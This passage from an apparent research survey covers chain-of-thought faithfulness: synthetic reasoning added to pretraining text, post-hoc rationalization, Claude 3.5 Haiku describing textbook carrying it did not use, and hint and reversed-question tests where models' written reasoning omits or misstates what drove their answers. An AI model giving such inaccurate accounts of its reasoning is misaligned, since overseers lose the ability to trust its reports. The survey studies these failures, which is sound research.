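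Training on real steps has not reliably made reasoning faithful. Maze models trained this way produced mostly valid traces on familiar problems, but validity declined as the problems got harder, and no one tested whether the models relied on the traces. The chess experiment gives the third link its best support so far, but a longer clean solution helped there, while a description of a real search did not. During reinforcement learning, the chess model trained on best moves and the maze model trained on random walls both gave better answers, but their written reasoning got worse.

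## Adding reconstructed thoughts to finished texts

A search program can print every step it takes, but hardly any web text comes with such a record. Several research groups, which already accept much of the hypothesis, have therefore tried to write the missing thinking themselves. In *RATIONALYST*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that people leave obvious connections unstated and that language models often copy these omissions from their training text. For example, a writer can say that Harry Potter used forbidden magic and was punished without adding that schools punish pupils who break rules.

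A language model can easily fill such gaps, and training on the result often raises test scores substantially. It is much less clear whether the added text resembles anything the author thought.

### The latent-thought model

Ruan and colleagues need pairs of texts X and latent thoughts Z to train a model on both, but the web supplies only the texts. They get the thoughts from an approximation, q(Z | X), which is a guess at the thinking based on the finished text.

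GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the first guesses at the missing thoughts. The researchers split mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and gave the model each chunk along with the text before it. They asked it to supply missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. One page included an instruction to center the data before a statistical analysis, and GPT-4o-mini explained why uncentered data would give misleading results.

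Each pair then went into training in one of two orders, chosen at random, with a marker showing which order to expect. The model learns to think and then write when the thought comes first, and to guess the thinking behind a text when the text comes first.

Ruan and colleagues used this method to continue pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, for 8 billion tokens. All but one of the training sets came from the same 480 million tokens of web pages. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems.

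| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of pages without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning written in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with their thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so its help alone does not explain why the thoughts worked better. The last row fits the theory less well, because a model trained on thoughts paired with random, unrelated chunks still kept about 85% of the MATH gain and about half of the GSM8K gain over repeating the original pages. A good part of the benefit therefore came from training on clear mathematical explanations, whatever text they were paired with.

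### Bootstrapping

A model that learns from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts may never get much better than GPT-4o-mini. Ruan and colleagues therefore had TinyLlama write its own thoughts, in a loop:

1. Train the model on a small set of pages with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini.
2. For each chunk of new text, have the model write four candidate thoughts while it can see the chunk.
3. Give each candidate a weight and pick one at random, favoring higher weights.
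4. Train a model on the text with the chosen thoughts, and return to step 2.

The weight of a candidate is

w = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

where every probability also takes the earlier text into account. A thought scores well if the model could easily have had it beforehand and if it makes the chunk easier to predict. It scores badly if it comes to mind mainly because the model has seen the chunk.

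Suppose one candidate thought has p(Z) = 0.02, p(X | Z) = 0.3 and q(Z | X) = 0.06, which gives a weight of 0.1. Another has p(Z) = 0.001, p(X | Z) = 0.9 and q(Z | X) = 0.09, which gives a weight of 0.01. (Real probabilities are far smaller because thoughts are long.) The text is three times as likely given the second thought, but the model is much less likely to generate that thought before seeing the text, so its weight is a tenth as large.

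This is a sensible correction for hindsight, but only relative to the model's own probabilities. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen thoughts approach those to which the model assigns high probability given the text. If human authors think in ways to which the model assigns low probability, more sampling will not reveal them.

Accuracy on MATH rose over three rounds, and over a fourth when the researchers fine-tuned the models before testing them. The models also beat one trained on the original text with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of models trained on the original text. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning.

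### Science, law and the wider web

Ishibashi and colleagues put more weight on the process of thinking than on background knowledge. The reconstructed thoughts include recalled definitions, comparisons of options and checks for mistakes, with plenty of "Hmm" and "Wait". The researchers placed such thoughts before each of 150,000 scientific and mathematical texts and 150,000 passages from US legal cases. They then continued pretraining Google's Gemma2-9B on each set, with and without the thoughts. They tested the models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using GPT-4o to sort the questions by difficulty.

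| Further training | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 41.3% |
| Legal texts | 66.7% | 44.6% |
| Legal texts with thoughts | 68.1% | 52.5% |
| Science texts | 67.3% | 43.9% |
| Science texts with thoughts | 69.1% | 51.8% |

Adding the thoughts more than doubled the small overall gains in both fields and raised scores on the hardest questions by about eight points. Texts with thoughts are longer, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared models after the same number of training tokens. Thoughts added to legal texts even helped with science questions, which suggests that the model learned something general.

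That may not have been the thinking of judges. A version of Gemma2-9B that Google had post-trained to follow instructions wrote the thoughts, and it may have passed on some of what it learned in post-training. The test prompts also included examples with thoughts in the same format, which only the models trained on thoughts had seen before.

In the largest of these experiments, *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to simulate an expert analyzing a finished document, then appended the analysis to the document. The analysis is a reader's commentary rather than an attempt to reconstruct the author's thinking.

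They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained with commentary averaged 43.9% across five tests, and the model trained on documents alone averaged 26.2%. On GSM8K, the scores were 50.1% and 19.2%, although the documents-only model's training data included about three times as many documents. After identical fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the models scored 82.4% and 33.8% on a set of 500 competition problems.

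Wang and colleagues note that their model nearly matched Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, which trained on 150 times as many tokens. This comparison doesn't count the tokens used to train Qwen3-8B, which wrote the commentary, and some of the gain probably comes from Qwen3-8B's skill passing to the new model. However, a stronger model does not always write more useful training commentary. In a separate experiment, commentary from a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave better results on seven of eight tests than commentary from one with 7 billion.

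Work on reconstruction has since moved to larger documents. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) covers whole scientific papers, and *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) covers the planning and file-by-file editing behind software projects.

### A thought that knows the ending

In all these methods, the model writing the thoughts can see the text they should lead to. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for instance, gives the model the start of a document and its continuation, and prompts it to write the thoughts in between. Evans and Wason put people in much the same position when they told them which cards were supposedly correct and asked for reasons, which people readily found.

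In an example from Ishibashi and colleagues, the original text is a textbook lemma about three nested number systems, F inside E inside K. A number is algebraic over F if it solves a polynomial equation with coefficients in F. The lemma states that such a number is also algebraic over E, and the whole proof reads "This is immediate from the definitions."

The reconstructed thought begins with a question about what the lemma says. It then gives an argument that the coefficients also lie in K, which is true but doesn't help, since they need to lie in E. The question "Wait, does this really follow from the definitions?" appears some lines later, followed by the right reason, which is that anything in F is also in E. The thought ends with the conclusion that both parts of the lemma are "immediate from the definitions" and a decision to mark the proof as trivial.

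An author who calls a proof immediate probably saw it at a glance, so the model seems to have invented the hesitation and copied the conclusion from the text. The script for Kyl and Graham also combined feigned second thoughts with an ending fixed in advance.

A simpler proof makes the difference easier to see. The claim is that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and the proof has two lines:

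n² + n = n(n + 1).

One of any two neighboring whole numbers is even, so their product is even.

The left column below shows a thought from someone who has only been asked what all numbers of the form n² + n have in common, and the right column shows one from someone who has read the proof.

| Written before seeing the proof | Written after seeing the proof |
|---|---|
| 1 gives 2, 2 gives 6, 3 gives 12. | I need to show that n² + n is even. |
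| Multiples of 6, apart from the first? | I can factor it as n(n + 1). |
| 4 gives 20, so no. But they are all even. | Those are neighbors, so one of them is even. |
| If n is odd, n² is odd, and odd plus odd is even. | Wait, does that work for 3? 3 × 4 = 12, yes. |
| If n is even, both parts are even. So it always holds. | So the product is even. |

Both columns are valid, and many teachers would prefer the right one. But the left column includes a wrong guess that is tested and dropped, and its argument for the conclusion is not in the printed proof. The right column goes straight to the factoring because the proof does, and its "Wait" could not have changed the outcome. A student who trains on many thoughts like this will always see the correct first move but not how anyone found it.

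### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Reverse chain-of-thought generation gives a model a question Q and its answer A and asks for the reasoning R that connects them. Developers use it because they have plenty of good answers but little written reasoning. But a model trained on R will later have to reason without A. Peng and colleagues call R's dependence on A "anchoring" and measure it in three ways.

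Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer steers the writing. At each token, it compares a model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer in view:

A_traj = average over t of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

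H is entropy, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and grows as the probability spreads across more options. After "I can factor it as", the entropy is close to 0 for a model given the proof. If it is much higher for a model without the proof, the first model's prediction relies partly on the proof.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the reasoning reveals the answer. If the answer's average surprise is 2 bits per token given the question alone and 0.5 bits given the reasoning as well, the reasoning has removed 75% of the surprise and the score is 0.75. A high score does not by itself show that the reasoning is flawed, because a sound derivation also makes its answer easier to predict.

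Peng and colleagues tested several ways of prompting a model to write the reasoning, on 5,000 examples each. They scaled the scores so that reasoning written without the answer marks the low end and a copy of the answer marks the high end.

| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get from question to answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Same, but do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
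| Same, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made its wording look slightly more independent, but the answer influenced the writing more than it did without the instruction. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. They did not look inside the model for such a process, so the comparison is only an analogy. A developer who checked only the wording would have thought the instruction was working.

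Their remedy has the model write an outline of steps such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack, each with a short description that leaves out results. The outline may contain "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. All three scores fell, and the share of reasoning that was low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%. But the model can still see the answer at both stages, and nearly half of the reasoning still scored above the halfway mark on at least one of the two measures.

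### Training on reasoning written backwards

Peng and colleagues also trained models on the results, using 100,000 questions from a public chatbot comparison site. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, which could already reason well. ArenaHard tests open-ended requests, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and AIME is a mathematics competition. For the last row, the researchers first fine-tuned the model that writes the reasoning to follow the outline format more reliably.

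| Reasoning used for training | ArenaHard | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary reverse reasoning | 50.8 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| With the answer hidden until the end | 51.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| With an outline | 56.3 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| With an outline, from a fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Training on reverse reasoning cut the AIME score by more than half, and the best remedy recovered only about 30% of the loss. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to a style of reasoning that is "linear, confident, and non-exploratory", which works only when the writer already knows the answer.

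This comes closer than the maze and chess experiments to the mechanism suggested at the start, in which models learn from authors who already know their conclusions. But the fall may have had other causes. The training questions contained little competition mathematics, and narrow training can damage skills it does not exercise. The AIME comparison did not include a model trained on forward reasoning about the same questions, which would have shown how much of the fall the visible answer caused.

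A smaller comparison, with 16,000 questions and scored only on ArenaHard, included forward reasoning, which the teacher model wrote without seeing the answer. Forward reasoning led to a score of 45.2, and ordinary reverse reasoning to 44.0. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Reverse reasoning did worse both times, but by far less than in its collapse on AIME. The outline method beat forward reasoning with both teachers, so a teacher can see the answer and still write reasoning that is useful for training.

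All of these scores measure how well the trained models answer. Peng and colleagues did not test whether those models' own reasoning had become less faithful.

### A model that gets the answer in advance

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measured whether a model needed its reasoning. To check tests meant to catch rationalized reasoning, they built a model that was sure to produce it. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on puzzles such as finding the largest island in a grid. Each prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it.

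Their necessity score compares the probability of the model's answer with its reasoning, p₁, and without it, p₀:

N = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.2 without it, N is about 0.88. If both are 0.9, N is 0 and the reasoning was unnecessary. As Liu and colleagues had predicted, the score of the model given the answers fell during training relative to the score of an ordinary model trained on the same puzzles.

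The result shows that the necessity score can detect when a model doesn't need its reasoning because the answer is in the prompt, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted to know. It cannot show that training on after-the-fact reasoning creates a model that rationalizes. Both models learned from the same reasoning text, and only the prompts differed. When the researchers removed the reasoning to compute p₀, the prompt still contained the answer, and a model that can read "the correct answer is 12" does not need to reason its way to 12. To learn whether the habit carries over, someone would have to test the model again without the answer in the prompt.

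### Thoughts written before the text

The obvious way to avoid hindsight is to hide the upcoming text from the model writing the thoughts. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this one word at a time in *ToW*. GPT-4o saw only the text before a chosen word, reasoned about what should come next and guessed. The researchers worried that a model given the whole document would produce "superficial paraphrases" of it.

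The researchers then had a second model compare each guess with the real word and edit the thought behind it. The model shortened thoughts that had been right, cleaned up those that had been close, and replaced those that had been wrong with the label "unpredictable". This cut the average thought from 67 tokens to 14. LLaMA3-8B scored 40.0% on GSM8K after training on the edited thoughts, compared with 34.4% for unedited thoughts and 17.3% for the same documents without thoughts.

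Even thoughts that began as blind guesses were edited, roughly as Hansard edits speeches, before a model learned from them, and the model learned more from the polished versions. The label does keep a trace of the failed guess, whereas Hansard's editing leaves no such trace.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, dropped the separate thought-writer. RLP stands for reinforcement learning pretraining. The model reads a document up to some point, writes a thought, and then predicts the next token, which it has not seen. The reward is the improvement in that prediction:

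r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ is the probability from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model, which predicts without a thought. Take the sentence "n² + n is always even", cut off before the last word. If the copy gives "even" a probability of 0.3 and the model gives it 0.9 after the thought in the left column, the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model had stopped at "multiples of 6" and its probability for "even" had dropped to 0.1, the reward would have been about −1.1. The model writes several thoughts at each point, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

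| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average score | Average after identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary pretraining on the same text | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with ordinary pretraining that used the same amount of computation. On a slightly different average, RLP reached 43.4% after 170 million tokens of text, while ordinary pretraining reached 38.0% after 6 billion.

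Researchers can also use prediction to judge thoughts by a writer who has seen the text. *REER-PT* (2026) describes a search for thoughts that make the real continuation easier to predict, with gains of up to 2.07 percentage points on several tests. The danger is that the thought which predicts a text best is one that gives it away. Jiang and colleagues, who filter their thoughts in a similar way, tell the thought-writer to leave answers out, which resembles the instruction that backfired for Peng and colleagues. RLP has no need for such a rule, because the model has no answer in front of it to leak. (It may still remember a document from earlier training.)

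RLP also meets part of the requirement for faithfulness, because it rewards a thought only if the thought improves the prediction. But the reward does not depend on why the thought helped. A model might guess "even" at once, write down the guess and add a false reason for it, and the guess alone would earn the reward. This is a realistic worry, since Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer before the model had written any reasoning.

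### Recovered thinking or useful text

The experiments suggest that scores can improve without the author's real thoughts or anything close to them, which would mean that better scores aren't evidence of recovered thinking. Wang and colleagues got some of the largest gains from a reader's commentary, which isn't meant to reproduce the author's thinking. Ruan and colleagues kept most of their gain on MATH after separating the thoughts from the texts they explained. Xu and colleagues got better results after trimming the thoughts.

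The match between thought and text accounted for about half of the gain on GSM8K, and thoughts beat paraphrases that contained reasoning. But a thought can fit its text closely by supplying a definition that the author knew by heart and never consciously considered. Such a thought would help a small model a great deal, even though it would misdescribe how the author worked.

Reconstruction may even worsen the problem it is meant to solve. If models learn to settle on a conclusion early because human authors knew theirs in advance, then thoughts written with the text in view add billions of tokens of reasoning produced with the conclusion already known. The fall in AIME scores is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it, and nobody has yet compared the faithfulness of models trained on thoughts written before and after seeing the text.

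None of these studies compared a reconstructed thought with a record of what the author had been thinking. One test could be to record mathematicians thinking aloud while they look for a proof, then have a model reconstruct their search from the finished proof alone. If its dead ends matched theirs more often than those of a model given only the statement to prove, the proof would contain some recoverable trace of their thinking. A modest success seems likely in mathematics, because people tend to make the same mistakes on a given problem. Parliamentary records would provide much less evidence, because they rarely contain any clue to what the editors removed.

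## How Claude adds numbers and how it says it does

Nobody can check a reconstructed thought against what its author was thinking, but researchers can check a language model's account of itself against at least part of its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. Claude answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Claude wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, but the computation they traced looks different.

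### Two paths to 95

One path inside Claude estimates the sum. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. A second path runs at the same time and handles only the last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a memorized entry for that pair gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

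Claude's account was therefore partly right. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, and like many people it has memorized the addition table for single digits. But the researchers found no step in which it carried a one or added the tens column.

They had first traced the bare sum, "calc: 36+59=". They also traced Claude's answer in the conversation, to check whether it had prompted a different method, and found the same steps.

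### How the researchers traced the paths

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one is involved in many unrelated tasks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute that reproduces the neurons' output using up to 30 million units called features. Only a few hundred features are active at any one token. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 6.

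The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped the weak connections. This gave them a kind of wiring diagram for a single prompt. The diagram describes the substitute rather than Claude, so they tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

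The method can miss a good deal:

- It takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on, so it shows what information moved but not why.
- The substitute reproduces the neurons' output imperfectly, and the diagram includes the remainder as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.
- Even where the outputs match, the substitute may have reached them in another way.
- People label the features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represented any sum ending in 5.

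Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successes.

### Whether Claude carried the one after all

The better evidence that Claude doesn't carry is that suppressing the features on the last-digit path left the rough estimate mostly intact. In the textbook method, the tens depend on the result of the ones. The altered answers don't settle the question, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a one, so the textbook method would have left the tens digit at 9 in both cases. The diagram has gaps, so it cannot prove that Claude never carries.

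Research on other models has not settled how they handle carrying. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a search for a "carry the one" signal inside a Llama model. The search seemed to succeed on examples in which a carry always coincided with a change in the answer's tens digit, but it failed completely on random examples. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models handle each digit position largely independently and suggests that separate mechanisms deal with carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a processing stage in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at which information about carrying appears. So Claude's account is probably wrong about carrying, but another model that gave the same account could be right.

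### Anthropic's explanation and the third link

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude learning to explain sums and to do them in different ways. In their account, it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them because training adjusted its parameters towards right answers, regardless of the internal method. Their paper states this as fact, while Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The weaker wording is better because the researchers observed the mismatch but did not test its cause.

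This comes close to the third link, that learning from records makes models' own reasoning text unfaithful. Human writing seems to have shaped Claude's account of how it adds, and that account does not match its computation. But the mismatch does not depend on anyone having edited the records. Children learn the textbook method for adding on paper, and a pupil who carries the one and says so describes her method accurately. A model trained on a word-for-word transcript of her lesson would learn the same explanation.

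The researchers also did not vary the training data. They studied one finished model, so nobody knows how Claude would have explained the sum if it had been trained on fewer schoolbooks. A direct test would be to train several small models on the same sums, pair the sums with a different method of explanation for each model, and then trace how the models add. If they all added in the same way but each produced the explanation from its own training text, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's view.

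The question may also have affected Claude's answer. A teacher who asks "how did you get that?" often wants the pupil to show a method that works, and Claude may have given one. People can also describe the method they learned in school when they used a different one.

Part of Claude's method comes from how such networks are built, which no schoolbook describes. Before a threshold decides whether it is active, a feature adds up separate contributions from its inputs. Write f(a, b) for that total when the sum is a + b. Then

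f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. No feature can recognize "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model needs an intermediate step, and the memorized entries for pairs of digits provide it. Even a perfect record of a person's mental arithmetic would leave this out.

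Claude's explanation also differs from most reasoning text because it came after the answer, so it could not have contributed to it. With longer sums, models often write out the carrying before they answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted 5,598 pieces of reasoning about four- and six-digit sums and found 195 in which the model explicitly added a carry from an earlier column. A model can read such a carry back and use it, so the same words that misdescribe a sum done internally may accurately describe one worked out in writing.

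### Training models to report their preferences

If models describe themselves badly because they imitate people's explanations, training them on correct descriptions of themselves might help. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self-Interpretability* with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using preferences the models could not have read about anywhere.

They set up 100 characters with one kind of choice each, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each choice involved five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100. Macbeth might care a great deal about ceiling height and slightly dislike quiet surroundings. A character picks the option with the higher total

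w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's score on one attribute. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character without ever showing them the weights. They then worked out from new choices which weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

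| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the control, the original models could not guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the later scores. The training on reports used only 50 examples at a time, and the researchers tested the models on characters whose weights were not in that training. Such a small number of examples suggests that the models already had much of the information but had not learned to report it.

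The last two rows concern characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. Common sense could help more here, because a model can guess what most people want in a breakfast cereal, then choose and report accordingly. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting, because learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught them to describe his tastes too.

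### Comparing a model with an outsider

Researchers can also test for self-knowledge by training a second model on the same explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes two tasks in which models predicted what Qwen3-8B would do. In one, they predicted how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. In the other, they predicted its output after researchers replaced part of its internal activity, for example by inserting activity from "Rome is the capital of" while it processed "Paris is the capital of". The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right.

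| Model making the prediction | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made most of the difference, but Qwen also predicted its own behavior better than Llama predicted Qwen's after learning from the same kind of examples, so Qwen apparently used some information that an outside model lacked. Some models are less of an outsider than others, though. In a third task, describing what Llama-3.1-8B's features respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, and far worse when the task was to describe the model's whole internal activity at a token instead of a single feature.

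Models trained this way learn to describe an earlier copy of themselves, because the training also changes how they behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked which version the explanations end up fitting. They trained Qwen3-8B to lower

−log p(explanation | question) + λ · KL(old behavior ‖ new behavior)

where the first part rewards matching the old explanations. KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original ones, and λ sets the penalty for drifting.

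Some drift remained. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behavior 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals. A model that only copied its training explanations would have described the old behavior, and without the penalty, the explanations did fit the old behavior better.

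Guo and colleagues also changed internal activity at many places in the models that answered questions with hints, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. The first model therefore seems to explain its answers using much of the same computation that produces them.

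### Accurate reports that bypass the computation

A report can be accurate without depending on what it describes. Someone who knows the season can guess a room's temperature quite well without checking the thermometer, but will be wrong if somebody has left the heating on. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in models they had trained to report internal signals, such as the activity of a single neuron.

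After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when Tang and colleagues overwrote the neuron's value partway through the computation, most reports did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had evidently learned to infer the usual value from other clues. The researchers then trained models on both natural and overwritten values, which fixed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali.

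The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers absent from the training. For neurons, the report was a number from a small added output layer rather than an explanation in words.

None of these studies trained a model to describe its arithmetic. A model could learn to write "I estimated the size and looked up the last digit" after every sum. Even if that were true, the model could be reciting it, just as Claude may have recited the textbook method. Researchers could test this by suppressing the last-digit path and checking whether the explanation changed.

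### Whether human text sets a limit

Models can learn to report random weights that appear in no document, so human writing does not limit how well they can describe themselves. Some of this ability may develop without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with particular words. The model then became better at predicting its own first and second words, although no training example involved such predictions. It may simply have learned to associate those words with the questions.

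These results suggest that polished text is not the main cause of unfaithful self-description. The models improved when they were trained on correct accounts of their own behavior or internal activity, which ordinary pretraining does not provide. Unedited transcripts would not provide them either, because they show how people talk about human decisions. Human text probably still influences the explanation a model gives without such training, which for Claude was the addition method taught in schools.

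The remedy depends on knowing the right explanation in advance. Plunkett and colleagues could calculate the weights from thousands of choices, and Tang and colleagues could read the neuron's value directly. If a model judges that a fourteen-million-pound bridge was good value, researchers can change the traffic figures or the questioner's hopeful tone and ask again, but this reveals only the influences they thought to vary.

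## Faithfulness tests on reasoning models and the rival explanations

For most questions, nobody knows in advance the right explanation of a model's answer. Researchers therefore look for behavior that the written reasoning can't explain, or for signs that the model had its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Many of these tests use reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering.

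### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as whether the right answer to every worked example was option A. The feature affected the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention it. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains that the written reasoning therefore cannot be the only route from the question to the answer.

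Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

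When a model doesn't mention a hint, the reasons it states may still be true. Zaman and Srivastava would call such reasoning incomplete, and *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could happen. A hint may influence many small choices in the reasoning without fixing the answer in advance. For example, a model asked about a bridge might notice the questioner's hopeful tone, list the benefits before the costs, and stop early. It would have relied on the traffic and tolls it cited, but the tone would have determined which considerations it reached.

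The results also depend heavily on the method used to judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on open-weight models and scored the same reasoning twice, once with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the judge and once with a two-stage pipeline.

| Model | Faithful according to the pipeline | Faithful according to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 90% |
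| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 75% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80% | 57% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 72% | 81% |

Sonnet rated the larger OLMo model above R1, while the pipeline scored R1 much higher. Both scores for R1 are far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but they don't measure how often a model is faithful in general.

Hint tests also work only on models that use the hint. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than its earlier models did. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to faithful reasoning (quoted in Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*).

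### Reversed and related questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models a yes-or-no question comparing two things, then asked again with the order reversed, so the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

In one pair of questions, the first was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

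The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards one answer, yes or no, on that type of question, and that answer was wrong for the version with lower accuracy.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
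| Llama 3.1 70B, pretraining only | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Reversing a question may also change which facts a model recalls, and a model that recalls a wrong date can reason faithfully from it to a wrong answer. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts and no change of argument, so differences in recall could explain some of them. They cannot explain the 18% in which the model kept its facts and switched arguments, as Gemini did.

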